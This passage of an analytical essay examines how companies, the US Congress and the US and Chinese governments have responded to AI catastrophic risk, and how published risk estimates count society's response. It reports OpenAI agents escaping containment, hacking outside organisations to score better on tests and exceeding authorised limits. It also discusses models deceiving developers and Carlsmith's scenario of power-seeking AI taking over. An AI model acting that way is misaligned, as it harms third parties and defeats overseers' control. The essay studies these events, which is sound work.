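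OpenAI did respond. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another of its models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences, fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has checked the fixes.

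Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Shelving the model was probably a larger commercial sacrifice than either pause.

The intrusion closely resembled the hacking in Hobbhahn's story, but people did not forget it in a few days. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, predicted that recent break-ins by AI agents would make cybersecurity a priority for the new Congress. One bill would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into computers, a rule close to the liability rule Tan recommends. Schubert's prediction has therefore been more accurate than Hobbhahn's.

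OpenAI mostly treated its incidents as security failures, and fixed those failures much as NASA repaired the shuttle between flights. Better containment is useful, but it does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's website makes a similar point with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose crew died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause and redesign the craft. AI developers cannot yet do this, because they train models without fully understanding what goes on inside them. A developer may therefore be persuaded by a warning shot that something is wrong and still not know what to fix.

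### Companies that wait for one another

The two test questions are about whether people would have acted in time, which nobody can answer for a catastrophe that has not happened. It still helps to ask the weaker questions of whether the same actors would do more if they fully accepted the danger, and whether a single decision-maker who knew only what those actors know would do more.

Leaders at several AI companies already recognise the danger. According to AP, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump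 administration's name for AI.) Both companies continue to build more capable models, so further warnings would probably not change their behaviour much.

A company with no rivals would probably develop AI more slowly. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's safety policy. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. But if every company adopted the same policy, at most one could pause, because only one can be well ahead. None would pause in a close race, which is when teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the strongest reason to cut corners.

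In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- coordination across the industry on the pace of progress
- cooperation between countries

Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

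Their words are consistent with a coordination failure, but they are weak evidence for one. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also pledged far more than they paid when they did not know the threshold. Slowing down means giving up revenue, so a company can blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway. If it would still prefer to race after every rival had offered to stop, the obstacle is a conflict of interest rather than a coordination failure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so at least one major company does not seem to be waiting for the others to agree.

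OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work without a promise that anyone else would do the same, which suggests that competition does not entirely determine what companies do. But each pause was short, and OpenAI was protecting itself as well as the public from further damage by its own agents. It is unclear whether any leading company would stop for a year.

The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with Trump in September. AP describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. Barrett's work on treaties would predict a shallow agreement like this. Audits could still be useful if they gave each company reliable information about its rivals' precautions, because a company that believed its rivals were being careful would have less reason to hurry. But the accord gives companies no reason to expect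 their rivals to slow down.

### A choice for Washington

The US government could solve much of the companies' problem, because a federal law could bind all the leading American developers at once. It could do this without a treaty, just as it can build flood defences without one.

Trump does not appear to think the danger is serious enough to justify such a law. VOA quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people have to watch. He opposes any "globalist regulation" that might hold it back. AP adds that he sees the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the American stock market. Only the competition is a coordination problem, because a president could give up an advantage more easily if rival countries did the same. A president who opposes regulation simply to protect share prices is treating the threat as less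 important than those prices.

American chip policy also suggests that fear of losing a race is not the whole explanation. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its powerful AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A government that thought its survival depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to approve such sales. The administration has since tightened the rules, and lawmakers in both parties want to add further limits to the annual defence bill.

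Congress has been more willing to act but has not agreed on what to do. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers and a president opposed to regulation. The Democrats won both chambers in November. AP reports that by early December several bills were circulating, some with bipartisan support, but it was still unclear which ideas could become law.

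The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to include AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not yet accepted her changes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

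The Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need at least 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Lawmakers also compete with one another. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

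Some opponents of broad regulation do not deny the risk. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials could abuse the power to shut down models, for example by punishing a company whose AI produced content they disliked. Cato wants a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. This dispute is over the remedy, so neither a more frightening warning nor more trust between companies would settle it.

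Voters seem to want action on AI, but it is unclear how much of this comes from concern about existential risk. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters could have given that answer because they were angry about electricity bills or because they feared extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but they may have been more concerned about local land, water and power than about the dangers of superintelligence.

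### Rules that wait for harm

Governments will be slow to recognise a danger if nobody has to tell them about near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines when the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report an incident. Most of the requirements apply only after somebody has suffered harm. Under SB 53, for example, stealing a copy of the files that make up a powerful model is not a "critical safety incident" unless the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, which may happen months later.

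The researchers found that only one trigger in the two laws does not require confirmed harm. It is in SB 53 and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. Their proposal would add others, including loss of control over a model and an AI that helps someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They borrowed the idea from the international rules on disease, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people it infects.

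Gomez and colleagues tested their own scheme on ten cases. It recommended a full international response in five, a lesser alert in two and no international response in three. One of the two lesser alerts concerned an AI agent that had acted against its developer's intentions, the kind of event that people worried about extinction most want to hear about. One of the three cases with no international response was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Even a scheme designed to catch near misses can therefore rank them low.

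The Hugging Face intrusion might not have met either law's harm-based triggers, because it caused no known injuries. Even with better triggers, OpenAI could not have reported what its agents had done until it knew, and the victim announced the attack first. Gomez and colleagues likewise treat the ability to detect incidents as the foundation of any reporting rule.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could have a similar weakness. If officials must show that a catastrophe is imminent before they can stop a developer, they may be able to act only at the end of the response window. A lower standard would let them act earlier but increase the danger of abuse that worries the Cato Institute.

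### Washington and Beijing

No American law can bind Chinese companies, so even a united Congress could not solve the whole problem. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

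Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as the two countries compete for supremacy in it. But VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's state news agency reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

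Such an understanding would be hard to verify even if it were in writing. An inspector can see a missile but cannot easily see whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation or merely approved it. The understanding also covers only how armies use AI, so both countries remain free to build systems that nobody can control.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days before the summit, and Beijing was threatening to retaliate. The dialogue's most useful part may be its channel for reporting incidents, because each country can benefit from it without giving up any capability. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, it could reduce the risk of misunderstanding while the AI race continues.

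The test questions give different answers for different actors:

| Actors | Would they do more if they fully accepted the danger? | Would a single decision-maker in their place do more? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies whose leaders are worried | Not much, because they already accept it | Probably |
| The White House, on rules for American companies | Probably | It already has most of the power to block or support them |
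| Congress | Some members would | Probably, because it could choose one bill |
| The United States and China together | Probably | Probably |

On this evidence, coordination is the main obstacle between the worried companies, while the White House seems held back more by failing to recognize the risk or giving it low priority. For the two countries together, it isn't yet possible to tell recognition and coordination problems apart. Neither government has said it would stop if the other did, so nobody knows whether mistrust is preventing them from stopping.

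### What if the threat is overstated?

All of this assumes that AI poses a serious threat. If it does not, a government that refuses to slow AI has judged the evidence correctly, and its slow response is not a failure. Experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, does not think that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with fairly ordinary precautions.

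The Hugging Face intrusion weakens the second part of their argument, because ordinary precautions failed to contain hundreds of agents at a leading company. But it does not show that AI could take control from humanity. Breaking into a company to do better on a test is much easier than surviving while every government tries to shut the system down. Sceptics can also fairly point out that companies have a commercial reason to describe their products as immensely powerful.

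How much this disagreement matters depends on how much harm the precaution would do. Suppose a worldwide halt would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe but, by delaying medicines and slowing growth, would do a twentieth as much harm as the catastrophe. The halt would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%. Suppose also that better incident reporting would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe and would prevent it in one case out of a hundred. Better reporting would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.1%. A government that thought the risk was 1% could therefore reasonably refuse the halt, but it should support better reporting.

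Many well-informed people would oppose a halt, so the absence of one is poor evidence of late recognition. The lack of strong rules on near misses is better evidence, because only someone extremely confident that AI is safe would think such rules aren't worth having. These rules could also help settle the larger disagreement by showing how often developers lose control of their systems.

### No agreed remedy

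Even if everyone accepted the danger and trusted everyone else, nobody could simply switch to a safe version of superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett (of MIRI) and Scher (2025) wrote that the field does not know how to ensure that such systems have goals compatible with human survival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods that researchers still need to develop, including ones for assessing the risk of losing control and for building reliable systems. In this respect AI is unlike ozone depletion, for which companies could develop replacement chemicals within a few years, and more like the village whose drainage channel would take too long to dig.

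Governments could instead stop AI development before the danger becomes too great. Barnett and Scher want them to prepare an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they chose to. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it, so it appeals to people who are unsure about the threat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since proposed an agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Governments therefore have a policy they could adopt after a future warning shot, although hardly any of them support it.

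Barnett and Scher judge that even if the American companies were united under one government project, there would still be a high risk of losing control, because the project would race to develop the same technology without knowing how to make it safe. In their view, solving the coordination problem inside the United States could produce one fast competitor instead of several.

A worldwide halt would avoid this but would require a great deal of cooperation. Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to learn how to resume development safely. If a halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, and each improvement in chips or training methods could make it easier to break. Governments would also have to fund safety research for as long as the halt lasted. If they used the halt as a reason to stop, it would not solve the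 problem.

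## How do published risk estimates count society's response?

Two people can agree completely about a danger and still publish very different figures for it. Suppose both believe that a new technology has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments ignore it and a 5% chance if they regulate it strictly, and that strict regulation is 70% likely. One warns the public of a 40% risk, while the other reports 15.5%, which is 70% of 5% plus 30% of 40%.

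The 40% and the 5% are conditional estimates: each gives the probability of catastrophe if society responds in a stated way. The 15.5% is an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for how the forecaster expects society to respond. A government deciding whether to regulate needs both conditional estimates, because the difference between them is how much regulation would reduce the risk. Someone who only wants to know the overall probability of catastrophe needs the all-things-considered estimate. Forecasters often don't say which kind they are giving.

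### Ord's one in six

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. This all-things-considered estimate includes his expectation that people will take the risks more seriously as the risks grow. If people carried on as they do now, he thinks the chance would be about one in three. He also thinks people might still have time to remove the risk that remains in his one-in-six estimate.

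Ord has already allowed for humanity reacting as the danger grows, so lowering his estimate of one in six to account for that reaction would count it twice.

The two figures also imply something about how likely he thinks a good response is. Let *p* be the probability of a good response and *r* the risk that remains after one. If a poor response leaves the risk at one in three, then:

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1/3 = 1/6

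| Risk remaining after a good response | Implied chance of a good response | Fall in total risk if that chance rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.3 points |
| 1 in 12 | 67% | 2.5 points |
| 1 in 6 | 100% | It cannot rise |

Ord's two figures are compatible with either the first or the last row, but his image of one bullet coming out fits the last row best, since it describes a response that he expects but that removes only half the risk. On that reading, campaigners should try to make the response better. In the first row, a good response would remove all the risk but has only a 50% chance of happening, so they should try to make it happen.

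The calculation depends only on the ratio between the two figures, so if Ord had overestimated both by the same factor, a response that removed all the risk would still have a probability of one half. But the ratio is a rough judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that each of his estimates for individual risks could easily be three times too high or too low, and questions whether even that is too confident. An error of that size would be larger than the difference he expects society's response to make.

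AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris that he gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they will then lose control of their future. Together these make a 10% risk from AI. If a poor response left this 10% unchanged, all the other risks combined would have to rise to about three and a half times his estimate to double the total. So he presumably thinks society's response to AI matters a great deal.

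The 20% figure does not show how society's response was counted. One person might give that figure because controlling such an AI looks fairly easy but companies seem careless. Another might think control is almost impossible but expect governments to stop development in time. Despite giving the same estimate, they would disagree about nearly everything a government could do.

Risk estimates can also fall either because society acted or because scientists learned more about the danger. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave about four years after the book came out, illustrates both with climate change. The world's emissions are now on a much lower path than the worst one scientists had considered, partly because people acted. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range makes extreme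 warming less likely, but only the lower emissions are evidence that society responds to danger.

The response to COVID-19 was less encouraging. Unity lasted a few months, although Ord had written in the book that a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth, would unite humanity. He found British spending on preparing for the next pandemic disappointing from the start, and American spending even worse. Experts had expected governments to spend heavily at first and then lose interest.

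### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the estimate into steps, so readers can see where society's response enters. He wrote before ChatGPT existed, and his numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

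| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
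| 5. Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Society's response enters mainly at steps 4 and 5. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, so step 4 requires that people fail to respond to them adequately. Step 5 requires that people also fail at what he calls correction, which means noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it. Regulation and liability also affect step 3, because they make unsafe systems less attractive to use.

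| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Correction twice as effective (step 5 falls to 20%) | 2.6% |
| Correction fails twice as often (step 5 rises to 80%) | 10.3% |
| Steps 4 and 5 both halved | 1.3% |
| Steps 4 and 5 both certain | 19.8% |

Even if society were certain to fail at both steps, the total would be only about 20%, because Carlsmith thought it fairly likely that nobody would build such systems by 2070 or that safe ones would not be much harder to build. By his figures, there was a 74% chance that something would prevent disempowerment once the first three steps had happened. Some of that 74% is luck, because the dangerous systems might turn out to have limited abilities.

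In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not say which steps had changed, but an earlier arrival of AI cannot fully explain the increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if step 1 were certain.

The steps are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at responding to AI. A good responder has a 40% chance of failing at step 4 and a 10% chance of failing at step 5, while a bad one has a 90% and a 70% chance. These average to Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. But a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage has a 69% chance of being a bad responder. The chance of failure at step 5 is then about 52%, and the total rises to 6.6%. Carlsmith meant his 40% to allow for the earlier failure, but he acknowledges that people find it hard to imagine this fully.

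His reasons for doubting that warning shots would be enough cover several kinds of failure:

- Developers might have no real remedy. If they penalise an AI for lying, they may only teach it to avoid lies that they would detect.
- People might fail to recognise the danger, because more capable systems would be better at knowing when they would be caught. Bad behaviour could become rarer just as it became more dangerous.
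- Some companies or governments might press on anyway and draw cautious ones into a race. Carlsmith compares this with climate change.

A government cannot decide from a single 40% for step 5 whether to spend money on technical research, detection or agreements. His list of early warnings included AI agents that break out of contained environments and gain unauthorised access to resources. The Hugging Face intrusion was a warning shot by that description, and the response to it is now part of the evidence about step 4.

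### A reviewer who trusted society more

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's report. One of the reviews, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), argued that correction would be "a lot easier" than Carlsmith presumed. Aschenbrenner expected dangerous AI to appear in a world already full of other AI systems, which people could use to defend themselves. Rivals would also keep it in check, much as states and companies check one another. If necessary, a navy could stop shipments of computer chips, and missiles could destroy data centres.

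He also argued that society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, American regulators paused a vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster. He thought doing so could have brought a vaccine forward by six months or more and given a country that tried it a huge advantage over its competitors.

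Aschenbrenner lowered step 5 from 40% to 20% and step 6 from 95% to 50%, which gave about 1.3% with Carlsmith's other figures. He also thought AI of this kind much less likely by 2070, which reduced his total to about 0.5%. He expected correction to be easier, and through step 5 this directly accounts for only a factor of two in the tenfold difference between their estimates. It also affects step 6, because he reasoned that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so one that they allowed to take over would probably have goals they did not much mind.

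Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Humans compete with one another, but that gives chimpanzees no control over their future. He also doubted that a frightening incident would lead to a worldwide moratorium. The AI responsible would have to be dangerous enough to alarm every major government but not dangerous enough to succeed, and he suspected that few systems would fall in that range.

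Ord and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from the same pandemic, but they were looking at different kinds of response. An overcautious society can keep a vaccine off the market by doing nothing, because a vaccine is illegal until a regulator approves it. Preparing for the next pandemic requires somebody to spend money. AI is closer to pandemic preparation, because American companies can train a new model without asking permission. The caution that Aschenbrenner observed would help much more if governments had to approve each powerful model before anyone built it.

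### Do very high estimates assume that society fails?

Some researchers, many of them connected with MIRI, think that advanced AI will very probably end in catastrophe. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has funded much AI risk research, suggested that MIRI's argument is almost more about sociology than computer science, because it assumes that people will react too late and fail to coordinate. He thought this was why many people found it overconfident. Stefan Schubert instead criticized a list of ten reasons to expect catastrophe, published by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, because only one concerned society's response. He thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction.

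Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that he needs only weak claims about society to justify his pessimism. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, and deployment here means using powerful AI without letting somebody else cause a disaster with it. If both are as hard as he believes, he need only assume that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts to match a problem's difficulty. He also assumes that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would.

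The claim about fifty companies would be much weaker with fewer companies. If each had an independent 5% chance of using such an AI, the chance that at least one would do so is 92% with fifty companies but 23% with five. How many companies can build dangerous AI depends partly on licences, export controls and security against theft, which are all choices a society makes. Moskovitz made a similar objection when he said that the deployment problem is part of society's response. Bensinger accepts that social assumptions affect how hard deployment is, but still thinks only weak ones are needed.

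Schubert also pointed out a tension between being unsure how society will respond and being nearly certain of catastrophe. Somebody can consistently hold both views if they believe that even a strong response would hardly help. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a strong response, and catastrophe is certain without one. If the response removed all the danger, the total risk would be 50%. For the total to be 95%, the risk would have to be 90% even after a strong response.

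Bensinger thinks a public panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, but he would still expect a catastrophe afterwards because the technical problem would remain. Whether he is right depends on how much progress researchers would make during the delay. If they had a 2% chance of solving alignment each year, twenty years would give them a 33% chance of success, and at 5% a year they would have a 64% chance. A halt that lasted until they succeeded, as MIRI recommends, would be better still. Bensinger's argument is convincing for short delays but applies much less to a halt that governments could sustain for as long as necessary.

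### Is there a sleepwalk bias?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert thinks people tend to underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they can see coming, which he calls sleepwalk bias. He suggests two causes. Extending a trend into the future is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "The river will flood the town" may be a prediction that a flood is likely, or a warning that there will be one unless somebody raises the banks. If it was a warning, the speaker was not necessarily wrong if the town stays dry.

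His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the Y2K computer fault. Each has problems. A reader objected that Malthus, often accused of wrongly predicting famine, had said only what would happen if the population grew without limit. Nobody has settled how much damage Y2K would have done without the repairs. Some of the other dangers may never have been serious, in which case the forecasters misjudged the danger rather than how people would respond to it.

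Another reader offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took reckless risks because they assumed that the authorities knew how to prevent a deep recession. Schubert answered that he had never denied that societies sometimes sleepwalk. To test his claim, it is necessary to know what people expected as well as what happened:

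| | People acted in time | People did not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster expected them to act | Correct | Too optimistic |
| The forecaster expected them not to act | Too pessimistic | Correct |

If forecasters have a sleepwalk bias, the table should have more cases of excessive pessimism (bottom left) than of excessive optimism (top right). A correctly predicted disaster is not evidence against the bias. The First World War seems to belong in the top right, because the London bond market stayed calm until late July 1914, which suggests that investors expected the diplomats to succeed. The 2008 crisis probably belongs there too. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. But neither these two cases nor Schubert's handful of cases of excessive pessimism can show which error is more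 common.

Schubert treats the bias as only one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons could outweigh. He thinks people who study existential risk may have overcome it, or even overcorrected. He also suspects that people do not distinguish enough between disasters that societies are likely to sleepwalk into and other disasters, so they will sometimes be too optimistic. He warns against using the idea as an excuse to do less, because a reassuring forecast can be as self-defeating as an alarming one.

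Correcting for society's response is most useful when a forecast extends current trends and says nothing about how people will react. It adds less to Ord's estimate, which already allows for a better response than today's. Bensinger would change his estimate only a little if he became more confident that governments would act, because he doubts that acting would be enough. Barnett tried to avoid ignoring people's reactions by forecasting steadily stricter AI rules, but the mixed results so far show how easily a forecaster can overestimate the response.

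### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a forecaster who judges danger perfectly could score badly if people act on the warning. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and another gives 5%. Governments act on the first forecast, and no catastrophe occurs. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster looks far worse, even though the warning may have prevented a catastrophe.

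Forecasters may have a reason to accept the bad score. As Schubert notes, a warning about what will happen "if no action is taken" is easy to ignore, because everyone knows that someone will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming and may do more good. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this to explain why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the media than in their papers. They fear that a forecast that allowed for new policies would weaken the concern that produces them.

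Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect. If the risk is 40% when nobody is worried, and each percentage point announced prompts enough action to remove one point of risk, announcing 40% would reduce the risk to zero. Announcing 20% would reduce it to 20%, so that forecast would be right. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that an accurate forecast of this kind always exists if the real risk changes smoothly with the announced one.

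Governments may respond to risk estimates abruptly rather than gradually. For example, they might do nothing until the announced risk reaches 25%, and then pass a law that reduces the real risk from 40% to 5%. Any announcement below 25% would leave the risk at 40%, and any announcement of 25% or more would reduce it to 5%, so no single figure could be right. Two conditional estimates, 40% without the law and 5% with it, would be right whatever governments did.

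Conditional estimates are harder to check, though. If governments pass the law, nobody ever finds out whether 40% was correct. Comparing the threats that governments acted on with those they ignored can also mislead, because governments respond most to the threats that look worst. Take two equally common kinds of threat:

| | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | How often governments respond |
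|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Mild | 5% | 2% | 10% |

A response at least halves the risk from a threat, whether or not the threat is severe. Yet catastrophe follows about 18% of the threats that governments respond to and only 8.5% of those they ignore, because most of the threats they respond to are severe. Comparing only these two rates would make responding look harmful. Forecasters should therefore state how much they think a response would change the risk from the same threat.

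### What a fair test would need

One reader told Schubert that testing his claim would take a representative sample of predictions. Researchers could collect every forecast of a disaster in certain newspapers in certain years, but they would also need to include reassurances. A sample of warnings alone would contain very little about the 2008 crisis, which few people predicted, and would miss most cases where people were too optimistic.

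For each forecast, the researchers would have to establish how dangerous the threat was without action, how likely the forecaster thought action was, and what people then did. Judges who do not know whether disaster followed should decide whether the action was adequate, since almost any effort looks adequate when no disaster follows. The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the action. Comparisons with places that acted late or did little can help, as in the dispute over Y2K, but those places often benefit from what others have done.

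The sample would also need to be fairly large. If forecasters expected inaction 60% of the time and people failed to act in 40% of cases, a sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to be sure the forecasts were biased. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 10 points. Even then, the results might not apply to extinction, which no sample can include.

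Forecasters could make the next test easier by publishing three figures: the risk if governments do nothing new, the risk if they adopt a particular set of measures by a particular date, and the probability that governments will adopt those measures by then. Others could score the last figure within a few years, whether or not a catastrophe happened. With enough such forecasts, they could find out directly whether forecasters expect too little or too much of governments.

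## How much weight should each failure get for a given threat?

A simple model can keep recognition, coordination and the remedy apart. Suppose a threat will cause a catastrophe unless people stop it, and let:

- *u* be the chance that the people who could stop it do not recognise it in time
- *k* be the chance that they fail to coordinate, given that they have recognised it
- *h* be the chance that the remedy then fails

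People avert the catastrophe only if all three steps go well, so the chance of success is:

(1 − *u*) × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *h*)

The numbers below are only illustrative. They start with a 20% chance that recognition fails, a 50% chance that coordination fails and a 20% chance that the remedy fails.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Halve *u* | 36% |
| Halve *h* | 36% |
| Halve *k* | 48% |
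| Halve both *u* and *k* | 54% |

Halving a step's chance of failure, *x*, multiplies the chance of success by 1 + *x*/(2(1 − *x*)). That is about 1.1 for a step that fails 20% of the time, 1.5 at 50% and 5.5 at 90%. Halving the chance of failure therefore helps most at the step most likely to fail. In this example, even perfect recognition would raise the chance of success only to 40%, because half of all attempts would still fail for lack of coordination.

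Halving *k* gains 16 percentage points and halving *u* gains 4, so a government should prefer to work on coordination unless halving *k* costs more than about four times as much as halving *u*. Progress on one step also makes progress on the others more valuable. For example, halving *u* gains 4 points at first but 6 points once *k* has been halved.

### Steps and layers

The formula that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use for their three layers of defence looks similar but works the other way round. They write the probability that a risk causes extinction as:

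*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. With the same numbers as before (20%, 50% and 20%), *p* is 2%, and halving any one of the three reduces *p* to 1%.

A response must get through every step to succeed, so excellent recognition cannot make up for a complete failure to coordinate. Layers of defense are different because a threat must get past all of them, so one strong layer can make up for two weak ones.

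The two formulas also lead to different advice about a part that nearly always fails. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of the three probabilities a given budget could halve the most times, and note that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so they would spend the money on preventing the impact and securing food supplies. When the parts are steps that must all succeed, a government cannot work around the weak one in this way. If coordination fails 99% of the time, the response will fail at least that often until somebody improves coordination.

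The steps fit inside the first layer. If a threat is certain to cause a catastrophe unless people prevent it, a 32% chance of success makes *c* 68%. With *g* at 50% and *e* at 20%, the probability of extinction is 6.8%. Halving *k* lowers it to 5.2%, while halving *u* lowers it only to 6.4%. If stored food and shelters could halve *e*, they would lower it to 3.4%, slightly better than perfect coordination would, but they would do much less to prevent deaths in the catastrophe itself. Arguments over recognition and coordination can therefore distract from preparing for both to fail.

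### When delays add up

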